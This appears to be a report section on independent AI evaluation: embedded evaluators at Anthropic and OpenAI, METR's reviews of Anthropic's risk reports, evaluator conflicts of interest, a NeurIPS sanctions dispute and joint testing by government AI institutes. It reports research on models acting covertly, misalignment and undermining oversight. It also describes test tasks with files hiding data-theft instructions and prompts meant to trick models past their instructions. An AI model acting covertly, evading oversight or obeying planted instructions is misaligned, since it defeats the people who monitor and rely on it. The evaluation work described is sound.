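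Company leaders took up the idea of embedded evaluators in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all posted in favour of it. More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, and also Arvind Narayanan and Joy Buolamwini, who are better known for work on AI's present harms. They set five conditions:

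- Evaluators should control what they write. Companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove sensitive material only for narrow reasons, and must finish doing so within a limited time.
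- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should be secure even if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The White House followed with an accord on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed later as SpaceX) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The plan left the industry to regulate itself. Microsoft did not sign, despite Nadella's support for embedded evaluators.

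The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

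On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received desks and company equipment, although Anthropic could still require some redactions.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The open letter has a stricter condition on other business, which Accenture may not meet because it formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude.

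### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's published work is the best test so far of whether a company will tolerate criticism from an evaluator it has given access. METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it received the new access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had used a survey of how its staff worked with its models, and METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions. It also noted that people are bad at estimating such effects.

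The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. One chapter addressed misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

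Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they were reassured mainly by the models' limited capabilities and much less by Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

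METR and Anthropic agreed on "low risk". If limited capability is the main reason for confidence, that conclusion becomes less secure with each more capable model, which a reader who saw only the agreement would miss.

The October review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not have the access announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

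### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next project was larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic announced employee-like access about nine weeks into the eleven-week project, so the project only partly tests the new arrangement.

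*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models and talked to the researchers who could explain them, but did not ask to try those models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An important piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

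The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8 times, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. The team said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised the old pace by about 80%. This split is even less certain than the total, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

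These estimates mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

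METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. We can't tell whether METR's review prompted this, but the review revealed a doubt that the public report had left out.

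### Evidence that only METR has seen

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, tell readers when a redaction mattered and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

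A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and refused to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

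There is a safety argument for the redactions. If the details would help every developer speed up its research, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the details are also commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction.

METR has published three reviews that were unflattering to Anthropic in some respects, which is good evidence that the company does not dictate METR's conclusions. The evidence that those conclusions are correct is weaker, because sceptics can't re-analyse the hidden data. If METR misread it, few people outside the two organisations could find the mistake.

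A second evaluator could check METR's reading of the files under the same confidentiality rules. Anthropic could also agree to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, since details of training methods probably lose much of their commercial value within a year or two. Neither step would help the parliamentary committee today.

Redactions don't always matter this much. METR ran a pilot with four companies early in the year and found that almost none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Redactions may matter most when an evaluator studies how quickly a company is progressing, because the most useful evidence is also what competitors most want.

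### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four partners: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

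Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project with a team of six. The table compares these two pilots with METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Main question | How fast is AI research speeding up? | Do models try to undermine oversight, and would anyone notice? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
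| What the company can keep out of the published report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

All three evaluators may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

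The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation, since studying those models is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. Transluce will study at least one internal model, but the public will see results only for models OpenAI has released.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against misunderstandings and false rumours. But if an employee describes a safety failure that left no record, OpenAI can keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

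Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and thinks the pilots may satisfy the White House accord but fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI has agreed to let METR assess misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, including searching for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

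According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI has already narrowed the project, perhaps so much that Apollo won't reach a definite finding. The public knows about this because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, readers might have seen an inconclusive report and assumed the question was simply hard to answer.

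Companies have some reason to be careful. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator who works at several AI companies would still be an attractive target for anyone seeking those companies' secrets, which may justify keeping the data on the companies' own premises. The risk of theft doesn't explain restrictions on publishing findings that contain nothing sensitive.

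Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have agreed to hire auditors by the accord's deadline. The auditors they choose and the terms they offer will show whether Anthropic's arrangement remains an exception.

### Access and evidence

Even full access wouldn't guarantee a reliable answer, a difficulty summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR's time at Anthropic is an example. Staff there said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. A less cautious evaluator with the same access could have published the much larger number.

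The two figures measure different things. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computing power to run it, and most of the extra experiments may fail. Evaluators need methods for drawing conclusions about risk from what they see, and those methods are still new. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

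Repeating an embedded evaluator's test is hard when the company owns the data and the model may change the next week. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, as the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet did, but it can't be used to check whether a company's monitoring works. Embedded evaluators could get some of the advantages of both by developing their tests in private and then publishing the methods without the company's data, so that other evaluators could use them at rival companies. METR is well placed to try this because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, as long as its confidentiality agreements allow it.

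### Shared donors and job moves

Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the links between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities connected with effective altruism. Wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the evaluators. Staff and board members move between the evaluators, companies and charities. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy.

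Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to a similar network around oil or tobacco companies. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. These replies may be right about individuals, but he is more concerned with the network's structure and how it looks to the public.

In a second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he examines AEF-1 and finds several gaps:

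- The checklist asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It does not ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months.
- A developer may not control its own evaluator, but the standard does not expressly stop a competitor from doing so.
- Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
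- Evaluators may soften their findings because they hope the company will invite them back.

The gap on employment has already mattered. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosure, which, to METR's credit, went beyond what AEF-1 required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have complied with the standard without disclosing the talks.

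Goodfire illustrates the question about competitors because it now assesses OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls the company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

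A few more questions would easily close most of the gaps in the checklist. OpenAI's rules for its pilots already cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods between jobs. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. But few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of them learned how at the companies, so a four-year ban on recent employees would exclude some of the best-qualified candidates. Disclosure would at least let readers judge for themselves.

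The hope of being invited back can discourage evaluators from criticising a company, and this is harder to deal with. METR's criticism of Anthropic is reassuring, but nobody can see whether an evaluator left out something harsher. Financial auditors face the same pressure, because the companies they examine choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. METR and Transluce avoid direct payment from the companies, but this makes them more reliant on donors.

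Political critics worry about those donors for a different reason. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism. Ties to AI companies could lead an evaluator to understate the dangers, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe might reward one for overstating them. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out, and an evaluator could lose the trust of both groups of critics. Using several evaluators with different funders, as the open letter's signatories suggest, would help more than asking any one organisation to prove it has no ties.

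### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies also have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted misuse, and worrying new capabilities. If one company discovers a way around its safeguards that might also work on its rivals' models, it can warn those rivals privately before criminals find out.

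The Frontier Model Forum also publishes guidance on third-party assessment. One type it describes is a "methodology review", in which an outsider checks how a developer reached its conclusions instead of rerunning all the tests. METR (2025) did this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained versions of the model for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become. METR recommended changes to the method, and OpenAI published a list of those it had adopted.

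This kind of review costs less than embedding a team for months, and advice that arrives before a release can still change the tests. It also gives the developer considerable control. OpenAI, which treated drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove a comparison between the published research and an earlier draft. METR's conclusions did not change, but the comparison had helped show how OpenAI responded to a request for clearer risk thresholds.

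An association of developers can agree on terms like "methodology review" and encourage members to accept outside assessment. But it is poorly suited to judge whether a member has behaved recklessly, because its members fund and govern it. It could not serve as an independent evaluator of any member under the open letter's first condition. A public reprimand could also make companies less willing to report their own failures to the association, and those reports are the most useful information it collects.

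## A sanctions dispute at NeurIPS and joint testing by government institutes

Governments can fund institutions that are independent of AI companies, but governments have their own laws and interests. In March 2026, NeurIPS barred papers from many Chinese companies, partly by mistake, citing US sanctions law. The testing institutes of nine countries and the European Union have been working without China to develop common methods for evaluating AI.

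### Four days in March 2026

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is a Californian nonprofit, so US law applies to it wherever the conference meets. On 23 March it published its 2026 handbook, which explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance for the first time, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The clause, reproduced in the blog post *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), classed peer review, editing and publishing as "services" that NeurIPS could not legally provide to anyone representing a sanctioned institution, and ruled out papers from those institutions.

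The handbook linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. The tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. According to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*, the companies in it included the chipmaker SMIC and Huawei, which had sponsored NeurIPS.

On Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or serve as reviewers or area chairs. Some people outside China also refused to help. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on Thursday that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, though the rule did not affect her.

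The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, joined in on the same day. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quotes its complaint that NeurIPS had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges". On Friday 27 March CAST went further. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) announced two measures:

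- CAST would stop accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026, and would spend the funds on Chinese conferences or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights.
- Researchers applying for CAST-funded projects could no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements. CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated it fairly.

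NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said the handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. It replaced the link and rewrote the clause.

The protests began before CAST's measures, so those measures may not have been the only reason NeurIPS gave in. NeurIPS had already posted a vague response on Thursday, and researchers in other countries were objecting too. The pressure probably explains why NeurIPS corrected the clause so quickly, but it had a good legal reason to correct it anyway.

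Chinese researchers had leverage. The blog post *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at only 12–15%, which is hard to reconcile with other counts. The Wire China, a business magazine, cites an analysis in which China overtook the US in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. The blog post also argues that losing reviewers would have hurt NeurIPS more than losing papers. That is less clear, because a boycott by authors would also have left fewer papers to review.

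### What US law required

The original clause treated several kinds of US restriction as the same. The table separates the two lists involved at NeurIPS from the one behind an earlier dispute at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US engineering society that publishes journals and runs conferences.

| US list | What it restricts | Part in the disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Almost all dealings with Americans, including services | The corrected NeurIPS clause covers only this list |
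| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | Americans' trading in the companies' public securities | The tool NeurIPS first linked to also covered this list, which includes Huawei and SMIC |
| Entity List | Exports of US goods and technology | Huawei's listing led to the IEEE's restriction in 2019 |

US law did not require NeurIPS to exclude Huawei's researchers, because the ban on buying Huawei's securities does not apply to reviewing their papers. The sanctions lists are easy to confuse, and an AI-generated summary on Caixin's website wrongly put both Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list.

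The corrected clause, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, bars only SDNs and anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". This is much narrower than the original clause, but Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, and NeurIPS doesn't define "affiliated". A university that shares a laboratory with a listed company can't tell from the page whether its researchers may submit. The page also mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

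Even the corrected clause may be stricter than the law. NeurIPS calls peer review for SDNs "strictly prohibited", but according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. US law exempts trade in information from sanctions, but the exemption covers finished papers more clearly than the work of reviewing and revising them.

Two earlier decisions by OFAC support a less strict reading, although neither settles the question. In 2004 it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, so IEEE journals could continue to review and copy-edit work from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. That decision concerned countries, not listed people or companies.

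The other decision came after OFAC refused to let a nonprofit feature five sanctioned speakers at a 2022 conference. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) reports that OFAC later accepted, within certain limits, that including sanctioned speakers at a conference abroad is not in itself a prohibited service. By that reasoning, NeurIPS might be able to let a listed researcher speak in Sydney even if it could not review the researcher's paper. But OFAC's decision was narrow, and a conference that misjudged it could face penalties, so the caution of NeurIPS's lawyers is understandable.

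### The IEEE's 2019 restriction on Huawei reviewers

In 2019 the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US government put the company on the Entity List. The China Computer Federation reacted much as it did in 2026. The IEEE's restriction applied to reviewers, so it was narrower in that respect than the first NeurIPS clause, under which NeurIPS turned away authors.

The two disputes also ended differently. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the US Commerce Department clarified in 2019 that its export rules did not cover peer review, so the IEEE could lift its restriction with the government's assurance. OFAC gave NeurIPS no such assurance in 2026, and NeurIPS narrowed the clause based on its own reading of the law. It could reverse that decision if OFAC enforced sanctions more strictly.

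Conferences could ask OFAC for written guidance on peer review, which would help all of them. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least have told researchers whether it had asked for an exemption.

### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

The Wire China reported that after the apology, CAST kept its position on NeurIPS papers and approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making them more competitive. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told the magazine that many of his peers would not submit to NeurIPS because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in several countries and had different priorities.

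These accounts date from before the May deadline, and NeurIPS has not published a breakdown of its 2026 submissions by country. A substantial boycott is possible even though total submissions rose by 42%. If, for example, 40% of the 21,575 submissions in 2025 (8,630) came from China and half as many did in 2026, submissions from everywhere else would have had to slightly more than double, from about 12,900 to 26,400. That is plausible, because ICML's submissions also more than doubled in 2026. NeurIPS's slower growth is consistent with some Chinese researchers staying away, but conferences grow at different rates for many reasons.

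IJCAI, another large AI conference, which met in Bremen in August 2026, offers some indirect evidence. The China Computer Federation had downgraded it from A to B in the conference ranking that Chinese universities use in promotions. Even so, Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that more than 4,000 submissions, over 60% of the total, came from China. It concludes that people may overestimate the federation's influence on where researchers submit. This is a reasonable guess, but we don't know how many papers would have arrived without the downgrade. A lower ranking is also a much weaker deterrent than a call for a boycott backed by a loss of funding.

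Attendance may be a poor measure of any boycott. At IJCAI, 669 people from China registered, more than from any other country, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer at the venue. Bo An, an associate programme chair, attributed much of the gap to strict officers at Germany's consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many visas. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December, and if few Chinese researchers attend, visa problems and lost travel grants could be part of the reason.

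AI collaboration between China and the US was already weakening before the dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that it peaked in 2019. Any further decline in joint papers after 2026 would therefore be hard to attribute to the NeurIPS dispute.

### Moving the conference abroad

Some researchers want the NeurIPS Foundation to leave the US. Roudi and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told The Transmitter they would favour moving conferences to places less likely to exclude people. Holding the main meeting in Sydney makes it easier for some researchers to attend, but it doesn't change which sanctions rules apply, because that depends on where the foundation is legally based.

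Registering the foundation in another country would help only partly. US sanctions also bind individual Americans, so a foreign foundation would still need to keep its American reviewers away from SDNs' papers. The new host country would have its own sanctions and visa officers. The foundation would have to find a country that all rival governments trusted, and that country's policy could change later.

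Changing who checks the rules would be easier. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* found nobody affiliated with a mainland Chinese institution on the foundation's 2025 board. The 2026 organising committee is more international and includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, but NeurIPS says the committee was "particularly saddened to learn" of the error. Its members evidently had little control over the clause. If some of them had read it before publication, they might well have asked why Huawei appeared in the linked tool.

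### The network of government institutes

A state network has a different problem, because governments decide its members. Government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the network promised to work on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The same ten members now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

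The network has no power to approve or ban a model. Its most concrete work has been joint testing, in which institutes run or check the same tests and compare their results. One institute usually leads. It chooses the test questions with the other members, who translate them into languages their staff know well. The lead institute then runs the models and sends the answers, with marking instructions, to the members, who each mark the answers in their own languages. A few members repeat part of the test on their own computers to check the results.

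The institutes' joint testing is mainly meant to improve the tests, so they can learn something useful even if the models are old or the scores are rough. Open-weight models suit this work because the institutes can download them without asking the developer for access. Private outside evaluators working inside AI companies have to negotiate that access.

### The multilingual test

The network's second joint exercise, led by Singapore, studied whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

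The full set had 699 prompts per language. Of these, 400 came from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Another 48 privacy prompts came from a Japanese dataset. The remaining 251, adapted from a Meta dataset, were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Some languages, including Cantonese, had only part of the set.

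A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and did not enable harm. People who knew the language then checked its decisions and overruled any they disagreed with. On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score.

Both models were usually a little safer in English, and results in the other languages were within about 10–15% of the English results. On privacy, however, one model's rate of acceptable answers was about 14% lower in English than in its best other language. Safeguards against trick prompts were the weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

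The findings about the AI judge are probably more useful than the models' scores. In six languages, the judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers:

| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Disagreement in Japanese was larger than the typical gap between English and the other languages. If most of the judge's errors went in one direction, an institute that relied on the judge alone could see a gap that didn't exist, or miss a real one.

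The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained the conditions for a successful test. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

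### Disagreements between the testers

The institutes also found problems with the design of their tests. Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but marked the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping was no longer a violation there. Canada strongly advised the network to allow for such differences when designing future tests.

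Canada's results also differed from the general pattern. In Cantonese, the models did worse than in English about as often as they did better. This is weak evidence against the overall finding, because the Cantonese set covered only privacy and intellectual property and left out the trick prompts that caused the most trouble in other languages.

It was also difficult to establish a shared definition of refusal. Vij and colleagues report that models tended to avoid a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem impolite. A test that counts only explicit refusals could therefore make a model look less safe in those languages.

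Vij and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses in the exercise. The reported results came from one run per language, although the testers had checked a few languages for consistency beforehand. Most languages had few markers, and markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The scores are therefore a rough guide to the two models, but the exercise gives stronger evidence that literal translation and automated marking can mislead testers.

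### Testing AI agents

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

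The fraud and leaks part had 158 tasks in nine languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent could not send real money. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data. In a third group, an agent could do harm through carelessness, for example by posting every message in a file when one of them contained a password.

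An agent could not pass by refusing everything, because refusing an innocent task counted as a failure. Seah and colleagues also used two AI judges instead of one, and had people record whether the agent passed and any invented details or muddled reasoning. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, which suggests that members without a large AI industry can contribute more than translations.

The reports on both exercises list nine of the network's ten members as participants. The US, home of many of the leading developers, is missing from both lists, with no reason given in either.

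### Points of agreement and open questions

The members also met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, to agree on how to evaluate AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of consensus. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they design it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
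- choose whether to measure a model at its best or in normal use, and set up the test accordingly;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- include uncertainty estimates and realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Bean and colleagues found that benchmark makers often ignore such advice. The network reported one run per language in its own multilingual test, which would have needed more work to meet the standard fully.

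The members left five questions open:

- whether evaluations should start from a risk model, an account of how the thing measured could lead to real harm;
- what to test first when money and staff are limited;
- how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, instead of just the model.

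The network had finished its first guidance document by July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside ICML. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. The guidance builds on work by the US standards agency NIST, so American work shapes the network's methods even though the US did not appear among the joint testers.

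Individual institutes published answers to three of the open questions. France's institute recommended starting with the decision a test will inform, and running light tests before expensive ones. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. Singapore's explained how to build tests for whole systems. None of these posts covered the question about risk models, which most directly connects measurement to safety.

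### Dropping the word "safety"

The network adopted its new name at the San Diego meeting, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK and US had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier in 2025. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

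There is a good case for the new name, since comparing methods is what the members do together. "Safety institute" could suggest that a tested model is safe, which none of these exercises could establish. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to mark an answer in Telugu. A technical name may also make it easier for a government to stay in the network after an election brings in leaders who dislike talk of AI safety. If keeping the old name would have meant losing the US, it could have done more harm than good.

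The case against the new name also rests on how the institutes' work is described. In 2024 the members said their institutes would help people understand AI's risks and suggest solutions "to minimize harm". The UK's announcement of the new name doesn't mention risk or harm. It describes measuring capabilities and building public trust, so that people adopt AI and the technology creates jobs. An institute with that mandate could measure a dangerous ability accurately but have no duty to recommend a response. Its government might also prefer tests that reassure customers over ones that embarrass an important company.

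The work published so far doesn't show that the network has abandoned safety. Its 2026 guidance still discusses dangerous capabilities, and the members agreed that safeguards need testing in different languages. But both joint exercises took place before the renaming, so they are weak evidence of what the members will choose to test now. The next exercises will be better evidence. If they cover only ordinary performance and reliability, critics will have been right to see the new name as a change of purpose, but the name will have mattered little if they cover biological weapons or attempts to escape human control.

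### Common methods without China

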